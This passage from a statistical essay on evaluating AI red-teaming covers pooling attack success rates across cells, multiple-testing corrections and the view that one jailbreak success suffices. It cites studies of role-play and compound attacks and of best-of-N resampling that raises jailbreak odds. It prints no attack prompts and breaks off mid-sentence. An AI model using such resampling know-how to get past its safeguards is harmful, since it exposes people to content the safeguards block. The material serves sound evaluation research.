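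Posterior predictive checks test the regression by simulating new tables from the fit and comparing them with the real one on features that matter for the decision. The number of cells with no successes is a good feature to compare. In the 576-cell design, a true rate of 15% in every cell gives about 256 such cells, with a standard deviation of 12. If the true rates vary as in the beta prior, the real table would have about 292, so a regression with no differences between cells would fail this check by three standard deviations. The highest observed rate is also useful to compare, and a regression without interactions will often underestimate it.

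Analysts can also compare versions of a model by cross-validation. Luettgau and colleagues use WAIC, which approximates cross-validation without refitting. On GAIA, most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%, which a plain binomial regression handles poorly. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that the beta-binomial version had the better WAIC. Attack prompts may well show the same pattern, with some working every time and others never.

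The data to hold out depend on how the model will be used. Leaving out one trial at a time tests predictions for cells that still have other trials. A team that wants to fill in empty cells should leave out all the trials of a cell, refit, predict its rate, and repeat for many cells. A team that wants to test claims about new requests should leave out whole base prompts. A regression can do well on the first test and badly on the other two.

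### Fixed prompts, new prompts and a stated mix of attacks

Once the team has fitted the regression, it has to choose which rate to report. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in the test, and the second is its accuracy on all the questions of that kind that the test could have included.

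NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its announcement, *New Report*, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, the simple average with its usual standard error had the widest intervals. Running several trials per question narrowed them, and multilevel (mixed) models narrowed them further, while the estimates barely moved. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, the usual standard error was too large because it includes error from the choice of questions, even though the questions are fixed. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

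The mixed models achieve this by making further assumptions, and the paper claims the gain only when they are well specified. The design was also favourable, since 22 language models answered the same questions, which gives a lot of information about how hard each question is. A red team with one target model and new prompts would have much less information about each prompt. The regression also describes how the questions vary. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on formal fallacies. On the table task they were more consistent on each question, but the questions differed more in difficulty. A red team could use the same breakdown to distinguish a cell where a few prompts always succeed from one where every prompt succeeds occasionally.

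In a red-team regression, the two kinds of accuracy correspond to two ways of handling $\delta_b$. For prompts the team tested, the analyst uses their estimated effects. For new prompts, the analyst draws effects from the fitted distribution and averages the resulting rates. Setting $\delta_b$ to zero instead gives the rate for a typical prompt, which can differ considerably from this average. If a typical prompt has a rate of 15% and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.74, the average rate over new prompts is about 24%, because strong prompts raise the average more than weak ones lower it.

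An overall rate also needs weights for the cells. Survey researchers call the method poststratification: estimate every cell, then average the cells by their share of a stated population,

$$\hat p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \hat p_c, \qquad \sum_c \pi_c = 1$$

Weighting each cell by its expected share of attacks, with the same weights for every model, keeps merged rates comparable between models. In the three-by-three example, suppose the team expects 70% of attacks to use role-play, 20% persuasion and 10% direct override, with the harm categories equally common. If the empty cell is given a rate of 40% and the other eight keep their observed rates, the weighted rate is 27%, compared with 21% if all nine cells count equally.

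The empty cell makes up 23% of this mix, so raising its rate from 17% to 68% raises the total from 22% to 34%. A large part of the team's headline figure would therefore be a guess. Analysts should carry this uncertainty through by computing the weighted average for each simulated draw from the regression, and they should publish the weights. The mix can also change, since attackers will move to whatever works.

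### Pooling over prompts and raters

The largest red-team example pools over prompts and raters but hardly pools over cells. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) took 363 harmful scenarios, each with a text-only version and an image version, and translated them into Mexican Spanish. They sent the originals and the translations to four models, and nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language, for a total of 52,272 ratings. An attack counts as a success when a rater scores the response above the lowest of five levels of harm.

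Their regression for attack success has random effects for the 363 scenarios and 18 raters, and fixed effects for harm category, attack type and AI model. Each fixed effect has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 2. They describe log-odds effects beyond ±4 as having negligible prior probability, though that probability is about 5%. The prior keeps coefficients finite but has almost no other effect. For example, it shrinks a coefficient with a standard error of 0.3 by about 2%.

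The seven scenarios that used compound attacks, labelled "other", had the highest estimate of any attack type. Their odds of success were 3.5 times those of the reference attack, with an interval from 0.9 to 13. Role-play, with 127 scenarios, had an odds ratio of 2.2. Differences between scenarios alone give "other" a standard error of about 0.66 in log-odds, against 0.15 for role-play. If the attack types were random effects with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, the estimate for "other" would move about halfway to the average and the estimate for role-play only 5% of the way, which would leave the two roughly level.

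Success rates varied widely between scenarios. The scenario effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale, so a scenario one standard deviation above a typical rate of 15% would succeed half the time, and one equally far below would succeed 3% of the time. As a result, the number of ratings is a poor guide to precision. The odds ratio between Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni has a narrow interval, from 1.59 to 1.81, because both models received the same scenarios. The interval for the odds ratio between illegal activities and disinformation is much wider, from 0.44 to 1.16, and more raters would not narrow it much, because each category has its own scenarios and disinformation has only 68.

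The main result is that the models rank differently in English and Spanish. In English, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time on Pixtral Large and 31.2% on Qwen Omni. In Spanish, the figures were 32.0% and 35.6%. Ford and colleagues argue that more lenient Spanish raters couldn't explain this, since leniency would move both models' rates in the same direction. The change in ranking is an interaction between language and AI model, which a regression with only main effects would have missed.

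Pixtral's drop is much too large to be chance, but the Spanish ranking is less certain than the reported interval implies. Each of those percentages comes from 726 responses with nine ratings each, and the regression has no effect for the individual response, so it treats nine ratings of one response as nearly separate attacks. If the nine raters always agreed, the 3.6-point Spanish gap would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, or somewhat less after accounting for the pairing of scenarios. It is safer to conclude that Pixtral's large lead in vulnerability disappears in Spanish than that Qwen overtakes it.

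The choice of raters also matters. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) analysed the same English prompts with all 12 available raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* and put the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19% to 20%. The bilingual study used nine of those raters and put it at 11% to 12%. If the responses and the counting rule were the same, the other three raters must have marked more than 40% of the model's responses as harmful. A random effect for raters can adjust for a strict rater when comparing models, but it can't determine which raters have the right standard.

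### A spread estimated from three groups

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice about which effects to pool. They took five sets of instructions from real red-team exercises and rewrote each for three harm domains at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An automated attacker generated 100 prompts from each version and used them against five open-weight models. Dropping failed responses left 20,812 attacks.

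Their regression has fixed effects for the level of detail, the length of the instructions, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm. Harm domain, source template and target model are random effects:

| Random effect | Groups | Standard deviation in log-odds | Typical change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.273 | 1.31 times |
| Harm domain | 3 | 0.214 | 1.24 times |
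| Source template | 5 | 0.144 | 1.16 times |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. The estimates point that way, but three harm domains and five target models are too few to tell which matters more. Even if the three domain effects were known exactly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between domains would run from 0.11 to 1.3, or from about half the observed value to six times it. For the five models, it would run from 0.16 to 0.78. The team would need more domains and more models to settle the question, because even thousands of further attacks on the same ones wouldn't help.

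The regression also has no random effect for the 45 rewritten instructions or for the individual attack prompts. Length is a property of an instruction, so the evidence about length comes from 45 texts that differ in many other ways. The regression treats the 20,812 attacks as independent apart from their domain, template and target, which probably overstates the very strong result for length (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 151).

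The regression uses one set of coefficients for level of detail across all three domains, although the observed success rates follow different patterns. As the instructions became more specific, the rate for physical harm fell from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%, while the rate for psychological harm fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Adding an interaction between domain and detail would help estimate how much those patterns really differ, and a random effect for each instruction would keep a few unusual texts from looking like a pattern.

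## The case for controlling false findings across many cells

A report that lists a model's weak spots makes many claims at once. A developer may spend a week on each listed cell, and outsiders may quote the list as evidence that the model is unsafe. Statisticians who favour correcting for multiple tests therefore argue that the team should limit how many of its claims are false, which it can't do by judging each cell separately.

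Suppose the team wants to list which of the 60 cells with ten trials each have a true rate above 15%. For each cell, it calculates a p-value, the chance of getting at least as many successes as were observed if the true rate were exactly 15%. Four successes in ten trials give a p-value just under 0.05, so the usual 5% test flags every cell with four or more. If all 60 true rates are 15%, the team should expect three false flags and has a 95% chance of at least one.

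Finer splitting makes the list longer even if the model stays the same. In the 576-cell design, where each cell has five trials, three successes are enough to pass the 5% test, and about 15 cells would pass by chance. Every entry on such a list could be false, and a reader would have no way to tell. (The winner's curse is a separate problem, since it exaggerates a listed cell's rate whether or not the cell belongs on the list.)

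### Choosing the family and the limit

A family is the set of tests over which the team wants to control its errors. For a list of weak cells, the family should include a test for every cell that could have made the list. If the team tests 60 cells and reports five, the family has 60 tests.

A long report can have several families of tests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), an evaluation of guardrails for AI models, divides its 54 tests into four families fixed in advance, each addressing a different question. One family of 24 tests whether the defences do better than no defence. After correction within each family, 24 of the 54 differences remain significant. The paper argues that one correction across all 54 would hide real effects for no benefit, because the four questions are separate. However, if each family has a 5% chance of a false claim, the chance of at least one across all four can be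 as high as 20%.

The team also has to choose the rate to test against. Here 15% is a limit set beforehand, such as the highest rate the developer's policy tolerates. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, recommend such limits for audits of whether algorithms treat groups equally, because a test against zero difference can flag differences too small to matter. They calibrate the test's false-positive rate at the limit, where an acceptable group is most likely to be flagged. Similarly, a cell with a true rate of 10% is less likely to be flagged than one at 15%. If the team instead estimates the 15% from the same table, that figure has its own sampling error and the simple p-values are no longer exact.

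### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni method controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false flag in the family. It divides the permitted error $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$ and flags a cell only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 60 cells and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is 0.05/60, or about 0.00083.

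Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this while keeping the same guarantee against false flags. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and flags all the cells before it. The thresholds can loosen because each flagged cell that really is weak leaves one fewer cell that could produce a false flag. Both methods hold under any dependence between cells.

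Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target. If a report flags 40 cells and two are wrong, the list is still useful, so they control the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of having any. With $V$ false flags among $R$ flags in total, the false discovery rate is

$$\text{FDR} = \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

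To keep this at or below $q$, the team sorts the p-values as before and finds the largest position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then flags the $k$ cells with the smallest p-values, including any that missed their own threshold. If no cell is truly weak, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, which lets the method flag more cells.

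Benjamini and Hochberg's medical example shows that the choice of correction can affect an important conclusion. A trial of two heart attack treatments compared 15 outcomes, and the p-value for mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. Only the three smaller p-values fall below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, so the difference in mortality is not significant under that correction. It is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, where the threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.013.

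For the 60 cells with ten trials each, the methods give these results.

| Successes in 10 | p-value at 15% | Bonferroni at 5% | Holm at 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 | Not flagged | Only after 59 other cells | If at least 30 cells have four or more |
| 5 | 0.0099 | Not flagged | Only after 55 other cells | If at least six cells have five or more |
| 6 | 0.0014 | Not flagged | Only after 24 other cells | Flagged |
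| 7 | 0.00013 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Holm's method hardly differs from Bonferroni's here, because its thresholds loosen slowly when most cells are unremarkable. Benjamini-Hochberg can flag a lone cell with six successes, partly because its 10% target is looser than 5%. If all 60 true rates were 15%, Benjamini-Hochberg would have about an 8% chance of flagging any cell.

### Cells that can never be flagged

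A cell with three trials can't pass Bonferroni's threshold, because even three successes give a p-value of 0.15³, or 0.0034, which is four times the threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg could flag a cell with three successes, but only if at least two other cells also had p-values of 0.005 or less.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than intended in small cells because they have few possible results. A cell with ten trials can have only 11 different p-values, and none lies between 0.00013 and 0.0014. Bonferroni's threshold falls in that gap, so a cell needs at least seven successes to be flagged, and the chance of any false flag among the 60 cells is about 0.8% instead of the permitted 5%. This makes the test much less sensitive. A cell with a true rate of 50% gets seven or more successes only 17% of the time, and a cell needs a true rate of about 76% to have an 80% chance of being flagged.

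In the 576-cell design, the p-value threshold is 0.000087. Five successes in five attempts just pass, with a p-value of 0.000076, and four in five fall far short. A cell with five attempts and a true success rate of 50% would be flagged 3% of the time. Cells this small therefore often go unflagged because they have too few attempts to test, and a report that doesn't say so will make the model look safer than the evidence supports.

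When cells differ in size, the team can recover some of the lost sensitivity. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) uses the statistician Robert Tarone's idea that a test that can never be significant can't produce a false flag, so it needn't count towards the correction. Suppose 30 of the 60 cells have three trials and the other 30 have ten. Dropping the three-trial cells, which can never be significant, raises the threshold to 0.05/30, or 0.0017, and six successes in ten are then enough to flag a cell. The team has to decide which cells to drop from their number of trials, without using their results.

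Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, go further, with counts from clinical safety studies in mind. Their version of Bonferroni adds up each cell's actual chance of reaching a given p-value and uses the largest attainable threshold that keeps the sum within 5%. With 20 cells of ten trials and 40 of five, Tarone's idea doesn't help, because even a five-trial cell can reach significance with five successes. At a threshold of 0.0014, Zhu and Guo's method gives each ten-trial cell a 0.14% chance of a false flag and each five-trial cell a 0.008% chance. These add up to about 3%, so six successes in ten are again enough for significance. The method is valid under any dependence between cells, but it gives no advantage when all 60 cells have ten trials, because accepting six successes as significant would bring the sum to 8%.

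### When cells share base prompts

Red teams usually put the same base prompts through every attack type and transformation. If those prompts happen to be easy for attackers, the model will look weak in every cell that uses them. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when tests are dependent in this way, but Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent tests.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the method also works under a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a high result in a cell with no real weakness must not make high results in other cells less likely. Their proof covers counts as well as continuous measurements. Shared prompts tend to create this kind of dependence, so the method is probably safe here, although no one can confirm from a table of results that the exact condition holds.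 The proof less clearly covers comparisons of each cell with the average of the others, because a high result in one cell then makes the rest look lower.

For any other dependence, they divide $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. With 60 cells the sum is about 4.7, which lowers $q$ from 10% to 2.1%. For a single cell to be flagged on its own, its p-value would then have to be at most 0.00036, a stricter threshold than Bonferroni at 5%.

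An expected 10% share of false flags is an average over many reports. When cells share prompts, false flags tend to cluster, so most reports may contain none, while in a few, most flags may be false.

A permutation test can account for the dependence between cells instead of guarding against the worst case. Suppose a team wants to test whether attack type and transformation matter at all. It takes each base prompt's verdicts and shuffles them among the cells that used that prompt, which preserves each prompt's difficulty. It then recalculates every cell's score, records the largest, and repeats the process thousands of times. The team flags a cell only if its score in the original data exceeds 95% of those maxima. If shared prompts make the cells' scores rise and fall together, the maxima will reflect that, and the threshold is often lower than Bonferroni's.

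The scores must account for cell size. Suppose 30 cells have three trials each, another 30 have 100 each, and all the true rates are 15%. The chance that at least one small cell shows a 100% success rate is almost 10%, so the 95% cut-off for the highest raw rate is 100%. No cell can exceed that cut-off, even a large one with 40 successes in 100 trials, a result that would be nearly impossible by chance.

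Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *LLM GerryMandering*, an audit of 738 cells. They described 10,000 invented people to language models and asked the models to judge their personalities, to find out whether combinations of identities, such as gender and sexual orientation, had effects beyond those of each identity alone. Because cell sizes varied more than twentyfold, they measured how many standard deviations each cell's score lay above its average in the shuffled data, then took the maximum of these standardized scores.

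Rahul and colleagues also found that shuffling labels the wrong way can produce many false findings. Some earlier audits had shuffled identity labels across everyone, which removes the separate effect of each identity as well as any effect of combining them. On synthetic data with no special combinations, a common measure tested this way flagged an average of 66 false cells per dataset. The same measure flagged an average of 0.03 when the researchers kept each identity's separate effect and randomized only what was left over. A red team looking for unusually effective combinations could make the same mistake. If role-play works well everywhere, shuffling all the labels would make every role-play cell look like an unusually effective combination.

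Their method would need adapting for yes-or-no verdicts. Even rounding the synthetic answers to a questionnaire scale raised the share of datasets with a false flag to 20%, because rounding creates small departures from the separate effects.

The main audit didn't test cells with fewer than 50 people, which excluded 47 combinations of caste and economic status. A separate experiment changed only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions and found that they interacted in 12 of 13 open models. The main audit had missed this interaction because it lacked data, so its lack of results for those 47 cells was not evidence that they were harmless.

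### Slices chosen after seeing the results

All these methods need a list of tests that doesn't depend on the results. Benjamini and Hochberg state this as an assumption, and red teams can easily violate it by merging the cells that stand out on a heatmap.

The three worst cells in the 60-cell example show about 12 successes in 30 trials combined, even when every true rate is 15%. If the team gives them a common name, say "fiction-based attacks on financial topics", and tests the slice as though it had planned it, the p-value is about 0.0008, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold for 60 tests. But by picking the three worst cells, the team has in effect searched all 34,220 possible sets of three.

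*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that when results guide the choice of metric, cut-off or subset, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number reported. It recommends fixing the analysis beforehand and reporting every configuration, including unfavourable ones. A subset specified in advance, such as all role-play attacks in encoded text, adds only one test.

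Teams will still notice patterns they didn't plan for. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), a paper on subgroups in observational research, notes that it is hard to control errors for slices found this way without splitting the data. As with estimating the top cell's rate, running new trials is usually better than splitting the existing data.

### Decoys and a held-out check

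*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure that splits the data and estimates how many findings are due to chance. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of test items, such as whether the question is long. On a discovery set, it compares the model's error rates on items with and without each property. It then shuffles a property's labels across items to make a decoy. The decoy keeps the same group sizes but can be related to the errors only by chance.

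Suppose there are $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, and that at a threshold $\tau$ for the difference in error rates, $R(\tau)$ real properties and $D(\tau)$ decoys pass. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on held-out items, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

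Repantis and colleagues tried this on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One dataset had 160 questions about linked tables, some of which they designed to need three lookups instead of one. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties on this dataset, and five of those six were versions of the three-lookup requirement. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, followed by the same held-out check, gave identical results on all three datasets.

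The two methods differ more when the data contain no real pattern. One test shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any reported pattern was false, and counted how often each method reported at least one.

| Dataset | Properties | Decoys | Benjamini-Hochberg, before and after the held-out check | JANUS, before and after the held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 200 | 5.4%, 1.4% | 11.0%, 3.3% |
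| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 6.6%, 1.6% | 9.9%, 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 4.6%, 1.4% | 23.0%, 8.5% |

The high rate on LongBench v2 comes mostly from using few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, one property can pass alone only if it beats every decoy. When no property is real, the best of all 141 is one of the 41 properties about 29% of the time, not far from the measured 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the rate before the held-out check fell to about 10%. Since exact p-values are available for counts like these, a red team has little reason to prefer decoys to Benjamini-Hochberg. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better.

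The held-out check was useful for both methods. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property had a 36-point difference in error rates on the discovery items, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.008. Correcting for the 34 candidates raised the p-value to 0.28, and on the held-out items the difference was 5 points.

JANUS also misses most moderate effects at these sample sizes. In simulations with one real pattern, it confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the true difference was 36 to 37 points in the two designs with few properties, and 46 to 47 points in the design with 41 properties. These simulations were easier than red-team data with sparse cells, because each property applied to about half the items, while a sparse cell holds only a tiny share of them. Finding no patterns on the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that errors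 there have none.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Automated red teams look at early results and send more queries where attacks seem to work, rather than running a fixed number of trials. This makes ordinary p-values unreliable. A team that recalculates the p-value after every batch and stops when it falls below 5% will flag far more than 5% of harmless cells.

E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is the payoff from a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, set up so that the bet returns at most one dollar on average if the hypothesis is true. To bet against a success rate of 15%, a team could multiply its money by 0.50/0.15 ≈ 3.33 after each success and by 0.50/0.85 ≈ 0.59 after each failure. If the true rate is 15%, the average multiplier is 1, so the team can't expect to make money. If the true rate is 50%, the money tends to grow. Five successes in ten attempts turn one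 dollar into about $29, six into $164 and seven into $931.

The team can keep betting for as long as it likes, even if it decides whether to continue by looking at its winnings. If the true rate is 15%, the chance that the team ever holds $20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called eBH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at least $m/(kq)$, and flags the first $k$ hypotheses. With 60 cells ($m = 60$) and a 10% target ($q = 0.1$), a lone cell needs an e-value of at least 600. Seven successes in ten are enough to reach it but six are not, though ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg would flag six. In return for this stricter threshold, eBH is valid under any dependence between cells, and the team can continue testing a cell that came close. Two more successes would raise the e-value of the cell with six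 from 164 to about 1,800.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind. One AI model searched for patterns in the behaviour of another, such as "the model writes longer recipes for this dish in French than in English". They first tried five methods in which the searching model used its own judgment to decide which patterns were real. They then retested each pattern with 100 new queries to estimate how many were real. The estimated false discovery rates were between 0.4 and 0.95, so nearly all the patterns reported by the worst method were false.

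They then added eBH, using half of the query budget to propose patterns and half to test them on new queries. This brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target but cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Part of the loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If a team allows for 100 and tests only 40, eBH requires 2.5 times as much evidence as it would if the team had allowed for 40.

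Their own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. That would normally break the guarantee, because results influence how many hypotheses the search tests. In DISCO's standard version, the search therefore chooses what to test next using only a rough category for each hypothesis's e-value, with no access to the target's responses. It also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds.

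The table gives the average number of true discoveries per run, with the estimated false discovery rate in parentheses. The investigator agent was the best of the five uncorrected methods on text.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| Adaptive testing with a fixed maximum | 4.4 (1%) | 4.1 (0%) |
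| DISCO | 7.1 (0%) | 6.9 (1%) |

DISCO found more true patterns on average than the uncorrected methods, so controlling false findings need not reduce the number of real ones if the search is designed around that control. It did worse on a task about whether image models draw mirror symmetry correctly, finding about one true pattern per run, compared with 2.3 for the uncorrected investigator agent. A simpler rule, which declared a finding as soon as its e-value passed a fixed level, also did well, with 7.9 true discoveries on text and 5.9 on images. But this rule doesn't guarantee control of the false discovery rate, and it exceeded the target rate in simulations.

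The tasks covered recipe length, symmetry, hedging, the colours of cats and the handedness of people in images, but none involved jailbreaks. The guarantee assumes that earlier queries don't affect later responses, which is reasonable for a fixed model tested in separate conversations. That assumption would fail if the developer were patching the model during the test. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in other ways, so a "true" discovery here is one that repeats under the same setup.

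### Comparing several models

Comparing models in pairs adds tests quickly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, points out that four models make six pairs. If the models are equally good and each pair gets a separate 5% test, six independent tests would have a $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%, chance of producing at least one false claim. The tests aren't independent because pairs share models, and in a simulation with 400 shared questions the chance was 19%. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%.

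Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models with similar scores on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three after Bonferroni or Holm. One of those three is borderline, since a different but equally defensible regression gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033. When every pair is compared, Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate exactly, but only if every model answers the same questions and the errors are independent. With clustered questions or missing answers, Mandujano Reyes recommends Holm or Bonferroni for a firm guarantee.

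When a red team compares every pair of models in every cell, the number of tests is the number of pairs times the number of cells. Four models form six pairs, so 60 cells produce 360 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00014. Comparisons in sparse cells can fail to reach significance even without correction. With three trials per model, the most extreme possible result, three successes against none, has a two-sided p-value of 0.10 in Fisher's exact test.

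### A list for claims and a list for testing

Many red teamers object that correction hides real dangers. The numbers above justify their worry, since a Bonferroni correction would miss a ten-trial cell with a true rate of 50% about five times in six. A missed weapons jailbreak could do far more harm than a week of engineering wasted on a false finding.

The best reply is to keep two lists with different standards. A list of public claims should have few false entries, because readers will treat each as established, but a list for further testing can have many, because a false entry leads only to some extra trials. Tang and colleagues draw the same distinction in fairness auditing, with a strict test for "violation certification" and a more sensitive one for "sensitivity screening", which deliberately accepts more false alarms near the limit. Benjamini and Hochberg had a similar use in mind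 for screening chemicals as possible drugs, where some false leads are acceptable but too many would burden the confirmatory phase.

Suppose one of the 60 cells has a true rate of 50% and the others 15%. The team selects every cell with at least three successes in ten trials for retesting. The weak cell is selected 95% of the time, along with about 11 others. The team then runs 30 new trials in each selected cell, roughly 350 in all, and applies the Bonferroni correction to the new results alone. A cell then needs at least 11 successes in 30 to be reported publicly, and the weak cell, if retested, meets that threshold 95% of the time. Over both stages, its chance of being correctly reported is about 90%.

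If the team had spread the same 950 trials evenly, each cell would have had about 16. The weak cell would then have needed nine successes to pass Bonferroni's threshold for 60 tests, and would have reached it only 40% of the time. The two-stage version is also valid whatever the team did in the first stage, because the final test uses only new trials and corrects for every cell retested. The team could just as well have chosen the cells by pooled estimates or by a tester's hunch. (Whether pooling can replace correction altogether is a question for the section on choosing which cells to act on.)

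Untestable cells belong on the testing list too, at least in serious harm categories, because three failed attacks are such weak evidence of safety.

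## The case that one success is enough

Many security testers would keep only the list for further testing. They argue that an attacker looks for the weakest cell and keeps trying there, so the average over all cells matters little. If a tester gets a model to give real help with a weapon even once, the model can give that help, however often it refuses elsewhere. On this view, red teaming shows which failures are possible, and a sparse cell is one that nobody has searched properly yet.

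Chouldechova and colleagues criticize many comparisons of attack success rates, but they exempt this kind of red teaming because it doesn't try to measure anything. A reproducible example also helps a developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Old examples are worth rerunning on new models, too. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

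### Small chances and many attempts

Much of the support for the security view comes from the earlier formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 392 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of at least one success. A cell with that true rate would show no successes in ten trials about 90% of the time, so its square on the heatmap would probably be blank.

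The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed. The original paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which samples many responses under different generation settings, and 31% for a rival, which optimizes text added to the prompt. But the rival got only one response per request, while the paper's own method got eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. If every response had a 0.56% chance of success, 392 of them would be enough to reach 89%. The two figures therefore don't show which method is more effective.

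Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, a method that gets about 50 tries should have to beat 50 plain requests to be considered effective.

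The formula only works if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which one attack sent the same text every time to a model with its randomness switched off. The hundred attempts differed only through small inconsistencies in how the server processed them, so they were closer to one attempt than a hundred. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. This check catches exact repeats but would miss a hundred refusals that are worded slightly differently.

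### Cells with the same average

Even if attempts are independent, a cell's average rate doesn't determine the share of prompts that succeed at least once when an attacker retries. The table shows this share for three cells, each with an average rate of 5%. In the middle row, the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so most prompts almost never work and a few work often.

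| Prompts in the cell | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Rates vary widely | 5% | 19% | 30% | 43% |
| 5% always succeed, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the team picks prompts at random and tries each once, the number of successes follows the same distribution in all three cells, whether it tries ten prompts or a thousand. To distinguish the cells, the team has to repeat some prompts, even though new prompts are better for estimating the average. The most useful prompts to repeat are those that have already worked. A second try on one of these prompts succeeds 5% of the time in the first cell, about 37% in the second and always in the third. However, ten trials at a 5% success rate have only a 40% chance of producing a success to repeat.

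Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real data. They reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 49 generation settings, taking 49 responses to each request under each setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 began to rise at much less random settings. More randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which can be enough to make at least one success in 49 tries likely.

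Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation and use it to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. They fit the beta-binomial model from the section on partial pooling, with a separate rate for each request. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeed at least once in $n$ attempts, their prediction for a larger number $N$ is

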